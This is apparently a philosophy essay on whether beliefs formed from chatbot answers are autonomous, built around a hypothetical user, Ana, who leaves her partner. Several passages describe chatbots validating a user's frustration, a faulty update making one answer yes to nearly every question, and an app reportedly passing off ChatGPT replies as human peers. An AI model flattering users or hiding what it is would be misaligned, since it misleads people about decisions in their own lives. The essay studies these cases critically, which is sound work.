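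By contrast, Guingrich and colleagues imagine a user who asks a chatbot for a nearby store with good prices and good products. The chatbot answers that Waitrose is closest and has a reputation for quality, but that ALDI, a little further away, is cheaper. The user goes to ALDI. They call this delegation ("research this; I'll decide"), since the user leaves the search to the chatbot but makes the decision herself.

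The example would be more convincing if the two shoppers differed in only one way. The second one asks a better question and gets a fuller answer, so the contrast may have more to do with the conversation than with how she formed her belief. It also isn't clear what the newcomer believes, since going to the same supermarket every week is closer to a habit than a conviction.

Another of their examples is closer to Ana's case. Someone asks a chatbot how to raise an issue with a romantic partner. It helps with the wording, which is ordinary cognitive offloading, but it also validates the user's frustration and suggests that the partner was inconsiderate or immature. The user comes to believe that her partner doesn't respect her, starts an argument on that assumption, and bases later decisions about the relationship on it. She takes the last step to this belief herself, because "inconsiderate"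 is a much milder charge than "doesn't respect me". Dependence allows for this, since it only requires the chatbot's framing to be one real cause among others.

That makes the dependence condition easy to meet. A friend who says "he sounds manipulative" can have the same effect. Guingrich and colleagues think a chatbot is different because it generates or frames the claim in a way the user wouldn't have come up with, rather than merely passing on a belief that someone else holds. But a therapist often does this too, and we don't usually say that her patients have offloaded their beliefs. And if Ana already suspected her partner, the chatbot's answer may have added very little.

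The definition is also inconsistent about timing. Guingrich and colleagues first say that a case counts as belief offloading if and only if it satisfies all three conditions. Later they say that dependence and commitment may be enough, and that offloading becomes stable with sustained conformity. Ana left within a week, and leaving was the most important thing she would ever do because of her belief. Under the stricter definition, she hadn't yet offloaded that belief when she left, so the looser one is more useful here.

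### A belief that lasts

A year later, Ana still holds her belief, even after an old friend of the couple tells her she was unfair to him. According to Sayre-McCord and Smith, the belief is now her own. According to Guingrich and colleagues, she has now met the last condition for having offloaded it, and they suggest that a belief at this stage may come with "attenuated ownership". The belief's persistence seems to make it hers on the first account and to complete the offloading on the second.

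Some of this conflict is only apparent. Sustained conformity requires only that a belief lasts. Sayre-McCord and Smith distinguish beliefs that happen to last from beliefs that *would* withstand pressure, and rely mainly on the latter. The newcomer in Cambridge goes to Waitrose for months, but if one remark about prices is enough to send her to ALDI, her belief was fragile all along and had never been tested. On both accounts, then, she does not fully own it.

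People have tested Ana's belief, and she still holds it. The two accounts use different senses of "own" here. Sayre-McCord and Smith mean that the belief is characteristic of her, while Guingrich and colleagues care about whether she can answer for it. They describe epistemic agency as the capacity to form, revise and endorse beliefs for reasons one recognises as one's own, but they leave open the minimal condition for owning a belief. So the belief could be deeply characteristic of Ana even if she can't answer for it.

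The answerability sense is closer to what we want to know about Ana. Authenticity was supposed to require more than finding a belief in oneself, and a firmly lodged belief is still one she finds there. Robustness can also be misleading. Guingrich and colleagues describe what they call a cascade, in which a belief connected to many others can change those too. Once Ana believes that her partner manipulated her, she may conclude that his kindness was calculated and that his friends covered for him. If someone then questions the original belief, these other beliefs seem to support it, and giving it up would mean rethinking two years of her life. The belief has become very robust without any new evidence, since its apparent support comes from beliefs she inferred from it.

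So whether the belief is hers in the fuller sense must depend on something besides robustness, perhaps where she got it, whether she can give reasons for it, or whether she would give it up if the evidence counted against it.

### Implanted beliefs

Philosophers have examined all three possibilities through stories about devices in people's heads. The best known is Keith Lehrer's case of Mr Truetemp. A surgeon secretly implants a device that measures the temperature and causes Truetemp to have accurate thoughts about it. He is slightly puzzled that he thinks about the temperature so often, but he never checks a thermometer. When he correctly believes that it is 104 degrees, most philosophers say that he doesn't *know* it.

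One common explanation for why Truetemp doesn't know the temperature is that he has no good reason for his belief. In *Epistemic Autonomy and Externalism*, Carter (2020) responds with a version of the case in which the device also gives Truetemp a good reason to think that it is 104 degrees and makes him base his belief on that reason. Truetemp still doesn't seem to know. In a further version, the device rewires his mind so that the belief fits in with the rest of his thinking, and Carter reaches the same verdict. Carter concludes that knowledge requires a belief to be autonomous as well as justified.

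The upgraded device is a problem for anyone who thinks that a belief is ours if we can give reasons for it. Truetemp could now give an excellent reason, but the device gave him that reason along with the belief. A chatbot can also supply both. If it tells Ana that her partner is manipulating her because long silences are a way of punishing people, she can repeat the chatbot's explanation to anyone who asks why she believes it.

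People also don't always need to be able to state their reasons. Sayre-McCord and Smith discuss Huckleberry Finn, who helps Jim escape from slavery while believing that he is doing wrong. They think Huck acts freely because he responds to the humanity he sees in Jim, even though he would argue against what he did if asked. Ana might similarly notice something real in how her partner treats her without being able to put it into words.

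To show that a belief's origin matters, Carter describes Ann and Beth, whose minds are exactly alike. Both believe that Cicero's scribe was Tiro, but Ann read it in a book, while Beth believes it because scientists brainwashed her until her mind matched Ann's. Carter holds that only Ann believes it autonomously, so autonomy can't depend only on the present state of a person's mind. This counts against any version of Frankfurt's account that applies to beliefs, because Beth could endorse her belief just as fully as Ann does.

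But a belief's origin alone doesn't determine whether it is autonomous. Carter imagines that Truetemp is able to drop his belief about the temperature, but examines it freely, learns that the device is reliable, and decides to keep it. It is then much less clear that he lacks knowledge. Carter therefore calls a belief non-autonomous only if the person acquired it in a way that bypassed her cognitive competences (or came before she had any), and as a result can't shed it easily enough.

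Carter uses "competences" to mean abilities that a person exercises while in good shape and well placed to find the truth, so it isn't enough that her mind was somehow involved. In one of his cases, the surgeons let Truetemp approve each belief before they implant it, but he is very drunk. In another, he is sober but has no information to go on, so he flips a coin. Carter treats the resulting beliefs as no more autonomous than the original one. Ana was sober and didn't choose at random, but she too may have been using her mind in poor conditions, typing her question at two in the morning after days of silence, with nobody else's version of events to go on.

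Bypassing probably also comes in degrees. Psychologists have found that people are more likely to judge a statement true if it is easy to read, or even if it rhymes, though neither has anything to do with whether it is true. When a chatbot gives Ana a verdict in clear, confident prose, her conviction may come partly from the prose and partly from the content.

Unlike the people in these cases, Ana asked for the answer. Carter argues that asking matters less for knowledge than for responsibility. A man who willingly takes a hallucinogenic drug and then crashes his car is to blame in a way he wouldn't be if someone had forced the drug on him. But Truetemp still wouldn't know the temperature if he had paid for the implant. Ana's choice to consult a chatbot may likewise make her more responsible for what she did next without making her belief any more autonomous.

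Carter also rejects a test he adapts from John Christman's work on autonomy, which counts a belief as autonomous if the person wouldn't feel alienated from it on learning where it came from. Suppose Truetemp learned yesterday's temperature from an expert meteorologist, but dislikes all meteorologists because one treated him badly when he was a child. He would feel alienated from a good belief. Or suppose he is delighted to be part machine, and so feels at home with the beliefs from his implant. How someone feels about a belief's source depends too much on attitudes unrelated to the belief. On this test, whether Ana's belief is her own could depend on whether she likes or distrusts AI, even if her evidence is the same.

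### Past causes and present reasons

Carter developed these arguments in his book *Autonomous Knowledge* (2022), where he adds that autonomy is what makes a belief ours. Critics have questioned both parts of his condition. Tweedt's review of the book, also titled *Autonomous knowledge*, focuses on the shedding requirement. Tweedt argues that a sufficiently advanced device could take over Truetemp's whole mind and also make him drop beliefs when he met good evidence against them. He could then shed his beliefs easily, so Carter would have to call them autonomous, yet Carter says that someone in this position isn't autonomous. Tweedt recommends keeping the requirement about history and dropping the one about shedding.

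A serious drawback of counting only a belief's history is that Truetemp could never make his belief autonomous, however carefully he examined it. The same would be true of anyone whose parents had drilled a belief into her before she was old enough to assess it, even if she studied the question for years as an adult and found that they were right.

Sylvan, in *On the Autonomy of (Some) Knowledge*, instead plays down a belief's history. He says that a belief's autonomy depends on the reason that sustains it now, not on the event that caused it. If Beth's mind is exactly like Ann's, her belief draws on the same rational capacities as Ann's does, and she may know that the scribe was Tiro. If her belief still shows the effects of brainwashing, the two minds aren't exactly alike. Sylvan also says that a dutiful North Korean who trusts state television out of patriotism can still learn about the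 local weather from it, provided it reports the weather truthfully.

What Sylvan says about Beth is harder to accept. If someone asked her how she knows about Tiro, she would presumably mention a book, because Ann would, but Beth never read it. Her reason is good as far as she can tell, but it is false. A defender of Carter can say that this is why the past matters. Unlike Beth, though, most people who get a belief from a chatbot can go on to find real reasons for it. Sylvan's view explains why it matters that they do, and why a bad origin does no lasting harm if the belief comes to be based on those reasons.

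### Two versions of Ana

Suppose a friend asks Ana, a year after she left her partner, why she thinks he manipulated her. In one version, she says that he went silent whenever she spent an evening with her friends and started talking again when she apologised. Twice he insisted that she had agreed to something when she had a note to the contrary. She hadn't connected these events until she read the chatbot's answer, but she doesn't mention the chatbot now because she no longer needs it. In the other version, she says that long silences after a quarrel are a known tactic of control. When her friend asks how she knows that *his* silences were a tactic, she says that she checked with a chatbot.

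The two women's beliefs can't be distinguished by origin, since both came from the same answer, or by robustness, if both women have held on to them equally firmly. Both beliefs probably meet Carter's condition for autonomy, because neither woman had an implant, and each read the answer, understood it and could have rejected it. His condition rules out compulsion, but a person can meet it without thinking very hard.

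Both women still conform to what the chatbot told them, which can suggest offloading, but the Ana who describes what happened does not seem to have offloaded the belief. She agrees today because of what she remembers about her partner, and would still agree if she forgot that she had ever asked. Guingrich and colleagues say that a person offloads a belief when she endorses it primarily because the AI did. Sustained conformity should therefore count as offloading only when the AI's endorsement is still her main reason for agreeing. Otherwise anyone who accepts a correct answer and later confirms it will count as having offloaded the belief.

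So the reasons matter, but the upgraded Truetemp shows that having an explanation isn't enough. Ana's memories could also be less independent than they seem. She may have remembered those silences as just a few bad evenings until the chatbot's verdict led her to look for a pattern.

Counter-evidence would help show whether her memories support her belief that he manipulated her. Suppose she learns from an old diary that his silences came after visits to his dying father and had nothing to do with her evenings out. If she begins to doubt that he manipulated her, her memories really were supporting the belief. If she at once finds some other proof of his guilt, and would do so whatever the diary contained, then she is like the mother with her son, and her explanation was not what supported the belief.

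The Ana who repeats the chatbot's verdict can't do much with the diary, because her belief never rested on when her partner went silent. She might type the new facts into the chatbot and drop her belief if its answer changed. She is open to new evidence in a way, but facts about her partner affect her belief only through the chatbot's answers. Relying on the chatbot like this could be sensible for her question about ibuprofen and warfarin, but its only information about her partner is what she tells it.

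Openness to evidence therefore seems to matter more than the other two, as long as the person herself responds to the evidence. Being able to explain the belief is a good but fallible sign of this openness. The belief's origin matters mostly because it can give her a reason to reconsider the belief. Carter allows for this in his book, as Tweedt explains, by arguing that people can lose knowledge when they learn that a belief wasn't autonomous. In one example, an FBI official tells a man that one of his beliefs comes from a memory implanted in an experiment.

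Nobody implanted Ana's belief, but she could make a comparable discovery. Suppose the company behind the chatbot admits that a faulty update made it answer yes to nearly every question like hers during the week she asked. If the chatbot's answer was her only reason for believing that he manipulated her, she has now lost that reason. She may keep the belief anyway, and on Sayre-McCord and Smith's account it would then be as much her own as before. If she also remembers the silences and the notes, she should go over them again, because the faulty answer led her to see a pattern in them. If she still finds the pattern, she can go on believing that he manipulated her and tell her friend why.

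## How a false belief can separate a choice from a person's values

Ana's belief that her partner is manipulative may be false, however firmly she holds it. If it is, she left a caring man. Nobody forced her to leave, and her refusal to live with a manipulative partner reflects her own values, but she lost a relationship she would have wanted to keep.

Philosophers disagree about whether acting on a false belief makes a choice less autonomous. In *Informed Consent, Autonomy, False Beliefs, and Ignorance*, Taylor (2024) calls the usual answer the Standard View, which holds that acting on false beliefs, or in ignorance, about what matters to a decision reduces a person's autonomy in making it. He defends the Revisionary View, which holds that false belief and ignorance do not in themselves reduce autonomy. Most of the dispute has been in medical ethics, where people often appeal to the Standard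 View to explain why doctors must inform patients before treating them.

### Why a mistake might make a choice less autonomous

Taylor makes a good case for the Standard View before he rejects it. He borrows an example from Tom Dougherty in which Candace asks Courtney to store a pair of antique skis. The skis once belonged to Stalin, and Courtney would refuse to store anything she knew a dictator had owned. In one version, Candace knows all this and keeps quiet. In the other, neither woman knows where the skis came from. We would blame Candace only if she knew, but Courtney's state of mind is the same either way. If she doesn't agree autonomously when Candace deceives her, it is hard to see how she could when both are ignorant.

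Taylor quotes an explanation from Sarah Buss. Sometimes a person does something to avoid a certain act, without realizing that it amounts to performing that act. In an obvious sense, she hasn't authorized what she is doing. Courtney authorized herself to store some old skis, but not a dictator's property. Ana authorized herself to leave a manipulator. But if her partner isn't one, she left a caring man, which she hadn't authorized herself to do.

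In a 2013 passage that Pugh quotes, Suzy Killmister argues that however autonomous a person's motives are, her action isn't autonomous unless it is suitably connected to them. Pugh gives the example of Sheila, who is thirsty and fills a glass from her kitchen tap. She has every reason to think the water will quench her thirst, but it is contaminated. Although nothing is wrong with her desire or her reasoning, Pugh says she isn't wholly self-governing, because her false belief keeps her from getting what she wants. Alfred Mele, who made a similar argument in the 1990s and returned to the subject in 2022, describes such people as "informationally cut off" from autonomous action, because what they believe or don't know leaves them with no control over whether their efforts succeed.

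The idea goes back to Aristotle, who held that people don't act voluntarily when they act from ignorance of their particular circumstances, such as what they are doing or what they are doing it with. He made an exception for people who are responsible for their own ignorance. The exception might apply to Ana, who could have talked to one of her partner's friends before she left.

Pugh sets two conditions on the beliefs behind an autonomous decision. First, the person must not be irrational in the beliefs that bear on it. In an example from Rebecca Walker, Maureen has HIV and refuses a drug that would greatly improve her chances of survival. She knows the statistics but thinks they don't apply to her, because either she will die in the next ten years or she won't. Second, the person must have the true beliefs that the decision needs, which Pugh calls "decisionally necessary". A man who agrees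 to a vasectomy without realising that it will make him infertile lacks one of these. He could lack it even if he reasoned well, for example because he relied on a badly printed leaflet.

### Which false beliefs matter

Neither condition requires a person to be right about everything, which nobody could be, especially about the future. The philosopher T. M. Wilkinson doubts that anyone has true beliefs about all their options, and concludes that false beliefs reduce autonomy only when someone has deceived the person into holding them. Pugh accepts that some false beliefs are harmless, but replies that this is poor evidence that all of them are. He therefore needs a way to tell which ones reduce autonomy.

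*Undisclosed Conversational AIs* (Marchegiani, 2024), an essay about people who mistake chatbots for humans, sets out two tests. Under the intention test, a false belief or gap in knowledge reduces a person's autonomy if she has to be right about that matter for her choice to fit her intention. Suppose she wants to go to Oxford and boards a train to Cambridge because she thinks it is the Oxford train. Her mistake reduces her autonomy because she is not doing what she intended. If she is on the right train but wrongly thinks it continues to Manchester, her mistake does not reduce her autonomy, because she is getting off at Oxford anyway.

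The materiality test comes from medical law, specifically the UK Supreme Court's ruling in *Montgomery v Lanarkshire Health Board* (2015). As Mental Capacity Law and Policy's *Informed consent* explains, a doctor had not told a pregnant woman with diabetes about a 9–10% risk that her baby's shoulders would be too wide to pass through her pelvis. The doctor didn't routinely mention this risk because she thought the chance of a grave problem for the baby was very small. Under the ruling, which Pugh quotes, a risk is material if a reasonable patient in the same situation would probably think it important, or if the doctor knows or should know that this particular patient probably would. Marchegiani keeps only the reasonable-person part and extends it from patients to anyone making a decision.

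The materiality test covers more mistakes than the intention test. A reasonable passenger choosing between trains to Oxford might care whether hers has a buffet car. If she is wrong about that, her mistake is material, but she still gets to Oxford as she intended.

The part that Marchegiani leaves out may be more useful for a question about Ana's own values. Suppose Ana's father used to go silent for weeks, and she promised herself that she would never live like that again. A reasonable person might put up with a partner's silences if they came from shyness, but Ana would not. Pugh raises a similar worry about the legal test, since rational people weigh the same goods differently, and facts about a hypothetical reasonable patient can't fully capture what matters to a real one. A belief is material to a person's decision if changing it could change what that particular person chooses.

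### Ana's decision in numbers

Some simple arithmetic shows how a false belief can change Ana's choice while leaving her values alone. Suppose that staying with her partner is worth +10 to her if he is caring and −20 if he is manipulative, and that leaving is worth 0. These figures stand for how well each outcome fits what she cares about. If *p* is the probability that he is manipulating her, the expected worth of staying is:

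10 × (1 − *p*) − 20 × *p* = 10 − 30*p*

This falls to zero when *p* is 1/3, so she should leave only if she thinks the probability is higher than that.

| Probability that he is manipulative | Worth of staying | Worth of leaving | Better choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.2 | +4 | 0 | Stay |
| 0.3 | +1 | 0 | Stay |
| 0.5 | −5 | 0 | Leave |

Ana starts at 0.2, which is what her evidence supports. The chatbot then tells her that men who go silent for days after a quarrel usually do it to control their partners. Suppose this is false and she has no good reason to trust the chatbot about it. She believes it anyway, moves to 0.5, and leaves. She still values a caring partner and dreads a manipulative one as much as before. But by her own values and evidence, she has given up an option worth +4 for one worth 0.

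If she had believed the chatbot a little less and moved only to 0.3, she would have stayed. She would still have been mistaken about silent men, and perhaps a little colder towards him, but the mistake would not have changed her decision.

Ana can decide to leave without being convinced that her partner is manipulative. At 0.5, she thinks it just as likely that he is a good man, but she leaves because the probability is above one third, the threshold set by her values. Another woman might care so much about keeping her family together that leaving would be worth −10 to her, so she should leave only if the probability is above 2/3. If the same chatbot answer moved her to 0.5, she would stay, because staying would have an expected value of −5. So it's impossible to tell from a false belief alone whether it will change a person's decision.

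The mistake can also go the other way. Suppose Ana's evidence supports 0.5, but the chatbot tells her that long silences are just how some men calm down, and she lowers her estimate to 0.2. She now stays, thinking staying is worth +4, when on her evidence it is worth −5.

Even true information can influence a patient too strongly. Pugh describes a patient who is terrified of a heart attack and whose doctor recommends exercise. Fitter people have a much lower risk of death, but vigorous exercise also brings a tiny short-term risk of a heart attack; one study found one such event for every 2.9 million hours of exercise. If the doctor mentions this risk, the patient may be too frightened to exercise, even though exercise is his best protection against a heart attack. Pugh would therefore replace the court's test with one based on how strong a reason the information gives the patient, and on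 whether ordinary people can weigh it sensibly.

Similarly, the chatbot could truthfully tell Ana that some manipulative men use silence as a punishment. If this frightened her enough to move her to 0.5, she would leave without having believed a false statement. Or it might not mention that many people go quiet because they feel overwhelmed. Taylor notes that Arnon Keren and Ori Lev think false beliefs reduce autonomy but ignorance doesn't. This is hard to accept in Ana's case, because a false claim and a one-sided selection of true ones could move her by the same amount, and she would leave for much the same reason.

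### When he really is manipulative

Now suppose that Ana's partner was manipulating her. She had the same conversation, believed the same false claim about silent men, and left. Staying would have resulted in −20, so leaving was the right choice by her own values. Her fear that he was manipulative was correct, but her evidence didn't support acting on it.

This choice passes the intention test, because she intended to get away from a manipulator and she did. She was wrong about silent men in general, but she didn't need to be right about them to get away, just as the passenger to Oxford didn't need to know where her train terminated.

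Pugh's rationality condition may give a different result. Walker thinks irrationality undermines autonomy because a person who chooses irrationally chooses on the basis of an error. Pugh finds this explanation incomplete, partly because an irrational belief can be true. He mentions Othello syndrome, the delusion that a partner is unfaithful, which may happen to be true. In his view, irrational thinking makes true beliefs less likely. He thinks it also prevents people from fitting their beliefs into a coherent picture of their situation, so a man who is right about his wife's infidelity may still misread what she says.

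Ana isn't deluded, and trusting a confident answer too much is a much smaller failing. But if she readily accepts whatever a chatbot tells her about people, she got what she was aiming for by luck. She deserves little credit for that, and she may not be as lucky next time.

A belief can also be well supported but false. Suppose a jealous cousin forges many messages in which Ana's partner boasts about controlling her. Ana examines them carefully, sensibly concludes that the probability that he is controlling is 0.9, and leaves. He is actually caring, so she has lost something worth +10. She met Pugh's rationality condition, but she lacked a true belief that she needed for her decision.

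This raises a problem for anyone who states the Standard View in terms of probabilities. As Taylor points out, its defenders can say that autonomous consent to a risky operation requires the patient to understand its chances correctly, not that the operation must work. We can check her estimate against the success rate in similar patients. But Ana's partner either is manipulating her or isn't. If the correct probability is therefore 1 or 0, she is wrong whenever she is uncertain. If it is whatever her evidence supports, then the Ana who read the forged messages was right, and the Standard View gives no reason to call her choice less autonomous, even though she left a man she would have wanted to stay with. Pugh avoids having to choose between these standards by treating both rationality and truth as relevant to autonomy.

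### Taylor's case against the Standard View

Taylor's first counterexample is the Canadian Health Coalition, which campaigns against paying blood plasma donors. Some of its members believe payment would make the plasma supply smaller and less safe, and would threaten free access to it. Taylor, who has written a book in favour of payment, thinks all these beliefs are false. But even if he is right, the campaigners choose a goal, work out how to reach it, lobby politicians and raise money. They seem to direct themselves as well as anyone does. They could also count as autonomous under several leading theories, including Frankfurt's, since they may fully endorse the desires they act on.

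Jehovah's Witnesses refuse blood transfusions because they believe the Bible prohibits them, and Catholics accept transfusions because they believe it doesn't. At least one of these groups is wrong, but we don't usually conclude that its members are less autonomous in their medical decisions.

The main argument concerns Seamus, who grew up in Scotland and knows about American animals only from Disney cartoons. He thinks raccoons are about the size of chipmunks, three to five inches long. When he first sees ordinary raccoons in America, he is horrified by their size and calls the police to report monsters. On the Standard View, he makes this call with reduced autonomy, because he wouldn't have made it if he had known how big raccoons are.

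Taylor objects that whether Seamus directed himself is a question about Seamus. His belief is false because of the size of raccoons, and no fact about raccoons alone can determine whether he directed his own decision. If raccoons really were tiny and he had met some giant ones, he could have had exactly the same thoughts and made the same decision, yet on the Standard View he would have been more autonomous.

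For Ana, the equivalent fact is what her partner is like. Two women could have the same evidence, hold the same beliefs and leave their partners for the same reasons, even though one partner is caring and the other is manipulative. Taylor would say that the women directed themselves equally well, but that only one was right about her partner.

He also argues that the Standard View makes autonomy a kind of success. Its defenders say that a person loses autonomy if she is ignorant of a "deal-breaker", a fact that would have changed her choice. The existence of a better option can be such a fact. Suppose a man agrees to date Jill, not knowing that Jack, whom he prefers, would have said yes. On the Standard View, he does not agree with full autonomy. Someone who buys a brand-name medicine, not knowing that her insurance would pay for a chemically identical generic, also lacks full autonomy. It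 seems that people could be fully autonomous only when they chose the best option open to them, which hardly anyone does reliably.

### Autonomy and consent

Taylor separates autonomy from consent, so he can hold that ignorance doesn't reduce autonomy without concluding that doctors no longer need to tell patients very much. He imagines a woman whose religion forbids anyone to cut human skin intentionally. She agrees to a biopsy because she thinks it involves only a tube down her throat, and her doctor doesn't know that she misunderstands. On Taylor's view, she is autonomous in trying to consent, because she directs herself throughout. But when she wakes up and finds an incision, she can rightly say that she never consented to it.

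Consent differs from action because it depends on the world being a certain way. A person who acts is trying to bring something about, and failing doesn't show that somebody else was directing her. But consent is agreement to a particular event, so if what happens is too different from what she had in mind, she hasn't consented to it. Courtney, for example, never consented to storing Stalin's skis. Taylor says that ignorance of better alternatives doesn't cancel consent, however, so the man who agreed to date Jill did consent. He suggests that the duty to inform patients may ultimately rest on their well-being or on respect for them as persons.

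Taylor's account of consent helps with patients, but not much with Ana. She doesn't need anyone's permission to leave, and she isn't giving anyone permission to do anything to her. If something is wrong with her choice beyond its bad result, the account can't explain what it is.

Consent would matter more if Ana had married her partner because she thought he was caring, and he turned out to be manipulative. His character is surely a deal-breaker, and it isn't just a fact about her alternatives. On Taylor's account, it seems she may not have consented to the marriage. Many people misjudge the person they marry, so Taylor's theory of consent risks being too demanding, much like the theory of autonomy he rejects.

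### Replies to Taylor

The objection about success is strongest against a version of the Standard View on which every deal-breaker counts. The woman who buys the brand-name medicine to cure her headache passes the intention test, because the medicine cures it. Her ignorance of the generic would matter only if she had intended to buy the cheapest medicine available.

People can also fail for reasons unrelated to what they believe. In one of Killmister's examples, a woman hits a man with a crowbar to kill him, but he survives. Killmister still counts her as autonomous, because bad information didn't cause her failure. To separate such cases from Sheila's, Pugh asks whether the person could easily have succeeded while holding the same beliefs. The attacker could have, with a slightly better swing, but Sheila couldn't have, because no amount of care would have made that glass of water quench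 her thirst. A patient who suffers a very rare side effect also passes the test, since the treatment could easily have gone well.

The test depends heavily on which facts we hold fixed. Pugh considers a patient whose body has an unusual feature, unknown to anyone, that guarantees a rare side effect. He says ignorance of the feature doesn't undermine the patient's autonomy, because the patient could easily have lacked it. But Sheila's water could easily have been clean that day too, so Pugh needs to explain why we may imagine away the patient's unusual feature but not the contamination. Ana's case has the same difficulty, because leaving her partner could have freed her from a manipulator only if we let his kind character vary. Pugh presents the test as only one way of identifying harmful ignorance, so he can admit other cases, but the test doesn't fully answer Taylor.

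The raccoon argument is also less decisive than it looks. Taylor accepts that a doctor's hidden intention to control a patient can reduce the patient's autonomy, so he can't object to the Standard View merely because it lets two people with identical thoughts differ in autonomy. He answers that outside facts count only when they essentially involve the person's own mental states. The doctor's intention meets this condition because it is about the patient's beliefs, but the size of raccoons does not. Defenders of the Standard View, however, appeal to the mismatch between the size of raccoons and what Seamus believes about it, which does involve his mental states.

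I think the real difference is that the doctor competes with the patient for control of the decision, while raccoons don't compete with Seamus for anything.

Taylor is right that false beliefs alone do not reduce autonomy if autonomy means only not being under somebody else's direction. But if it also means living by one's own values, then autonomy depends partly on facts about the world, because they help determine whether a person's life fits those values.

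In *False Beliefs and the Epistemic Conditions for Autonomy*, Jovchevski takes a position between the two views. He argues that a false belief alone doesn't make an action non-autonomous, but that some false beliefs do when they result from another person's intention to make the believer fall short of instrumental rationality, the ideal of choosing suitable means to one's ends. On this view, Ana's mistake about silent men would make her choice non-autonomous only if someone had meant to mislead her in this way. But she would have lost the same relationship whether or not anyone had meant to mislead her.

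### Directing oneself away from what one values

Pugh suggests that people disagree about false beliefs because they have different parts of autonomy in mind. Ana endorses her desire to leave a manipulator, so the reflective part of her decision is sound. The problem is in the cognitive part, which consists of her beliefs and understanding. Anyone who thinks autonomy consists only of reflection will side with Taylor.

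Enoch distinguishes sovereignty from non-alienation. Ana had the final say about leaving, so she kept her sovereignty. Enoch (2020), in *False Consciousness for Liberals, Part I*, says that a person has non-alienation to the extent that her values or deep commitments determine the matter in question. A defender of the Revisionary View could say that Ana was also non-alienated, because her values determined what she did, given what she believed. She left because she won't live with a manipulator.

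But by that reasoning, the passenger on the Cambridge train would be carrying out her plan to go to Oxford. Her plan explains why she boarded, but she isn't doing what she planned. Enoch also describes non-alienation as living *according to* one's deep commitments, and says it is a more objective matter than whether someone feels alienated. Ana may feel relieved and proud of herself for leaving, but if her partner was caring, she has still given up the kind of relationship she is committed to keeping.

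So it seems a person can lose non-alienation but keep sovereignty, meaning that they still direct themselves. Enoch finds it hard to think of a clean example. He tentatively suggests a woman with a deep commitment to sexual modesty who gives in to temptation one evening and initiates sex with a man she is having a drink with. One could doubt that her commitment was as deep as she thought. Ana's case avoids this doubt because she acts on her commitment without weakness of will and is wrong only about her partner.

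The same reading fits most of Taylor's examples. If he is right about plasma, the campaigners skilfully direct themselves towards a result that would harm the patients they want to help. Seamus also directs himself, but he presumably didn't want to call the police about ordinary raccoons. The religious cases are more complicated, because a Jehovah's Witness who refuses blood may have two aims. She succeeds in being faithful to her convictions whatever God has commanded, but if she also wants to do what God actually commands, she may be failing without any way of finding out.

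This division matters because it affects what other people may do. Suppose Ana's sister knows that the chatbot was wrong about silent men and that Ana's partner had gone quiet because his father was dying. If Ana's false belief meant that she was no longer directing herself, her sister could hide the car keys and say that this didn't override any decision of Ana's. But Ana is still directing herself, so hiding the keys would take the decision away from her. Her sister can tell her about the father instead. If Ana then goes back to 0.2, she will have her own reasons to stay.

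## False beliefs about what the chatbot is

Ana may have been wrong about her partner, and she could also have been wrong about what she was talking to. Suppose she had put her question to "Maya" in the chat window of an advice service, thinking Maya was a person, when a program was writing the replies. Even if the verdict was true, she would have had a false belief about where it came from.

### Taking a chatbot for a person

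Marchegiani argues that people who mistake a chatbot for a human lose autonomy over choices they make in that conversation. The mistake is easy to make. In a 2023 study she cites, people could tell humans from chatbots only 60% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing. She thinks we can't expect people to test everyone they chat with online. Companies also have a reason not to disclose that they use chatbots, because customers respond badly when they know they're talking to one.

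She compares the mistake to the "hi mum" scam. A fraudster texts a woman from an unfamiliar number, pretending to be her child and claiming to have lost their phone and need money for a cab. The mother pays to protect her child, but the money goes to the fraudster, so paying does not serve her purpose. No reasonable person would have paid knowing who had sent the text. The mother's false belief therefore reduces her autonomy by both the intention test and the materiality test.

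Marchegiani argues that an undisclosed chatbot amounts to a "hi fellow human" scam. People follow certain norms with one another, such as courtesy, because other people have certain features, such as feelings. A chatbot lacks those features, so a user who follows the norms with it isn't doing what she means to do. In Marchegiani's example, Smith reports a spam post through a social media site's help chat without knowing that a chatbot is answering. She stays polite because she doesn't want to offend an employee, and she answers questions about how she uses the site because she wants to keep up a connection with whoever is helping her. She may also assume that a human will forget some details and be discreet about the rest. Marchegiani concludes that the false belief undermines Smith's autonomy both in staying polite and in answering the questions.

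### Which of Smith's choices depend on the mistake

Smith at least did what she wanted to do, which was report the spam, whereas the mother wanted to protect her child and didn't. Smith would presumably have reported it to a chatbot too. If she lost any autonomy, it was over how she behaved in the conversation.

Her politeness achieved its aim if she wanted to avoid hurting anyone's feelings, because there was nobody to hurt, but not if she wanted to make a tired employee's shift a little easier.

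Smith may also have had no such aim. Ferrario, Vinay and colleagues (2026), in *A Scoping Review of the Ethical Perspectives on Anthropomorphising*, mention the "computers are social actors" research, which found that people routinely apply social norms to machines they know are machines. If Smith types "please" to everything, her belief about the employee's feelings doesn't explain her politeness, and correcting it wouldn't change how she writes. Marchegiani could reply that politeness is only reasonable towards something that can take offence. But a habit of courtesy saves people from deciding each time who deserves it, and Smith might well want to keep that habit even if it is sometimes wasted on a program.

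Her openness is more of a worry, since she may tell an employee things she would never type into a database. But the company can store a chat with an employee just as easily. If knowing the chat could be stored would have stopped her, her mistake was about record-keeping, and it would have been the same mistake if she had been chatting with a human.

Marchegiani's argument is strongest when someone wants to talk to a person. Meadi, Sillekens and colleagues (2025), in *Exploring the Ethical Challenges of Conversational AI in Mental Health Care*, report the charge that Koko, a peer-to-peer counselling app, deceived its users by answering them with ChatGPT instead of peers. Suppose Ana wrote to such an app and read, "I stayed with a man like that for six years." She would take it as testimony from someone who had been through the same thing, and might reasonably give it some weight. If no such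 woman exists, Ana never had the evidence she relied on, and she didn't get the company she went there for. Her case is much closer to the "hi mum" scam than Smith's politeness is.

### Knowing that it is a machine

In the original case, Ana knew she was asking a chatbot. She could still have believed that it cared about her, understood her situation, or judged it as an impartial expert would.

In her 2025 article, *Anthropomorphism, False Beliefs, and Conversational AIs*, Marchegiani broadens her concern to cases where users wrongly credit a chatbot with human-like traits. Ferrario and colleagues report that she sees these "anthropomorphic false beliefs" and their effect on autonomy as the central problem. She doesn't rest her case on deception, because deception may require an intention to mislead, and it isn't clear that every human-like chatbot involves one.

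Ferrario and colleagues reviewed 22 works on the ethics of human-like chatbots and found that these works focus on three things users attribute to chatbots. Users may credit a chatbot with expertise, which the reviewed works link to relying too much on its advice. They may credit it with empathy, and then tell it more about themselves or put off seeking help elsewhere. They may also give it a social role, such as friend or partner, and expect loyalty from it. Only six of the 22 works report empirical studies, so much of this is argument about what such beliefs might do. A meta-analysis described in the review found that human-like cues have a small positive effect on users' social responses to chatbots, including trust.

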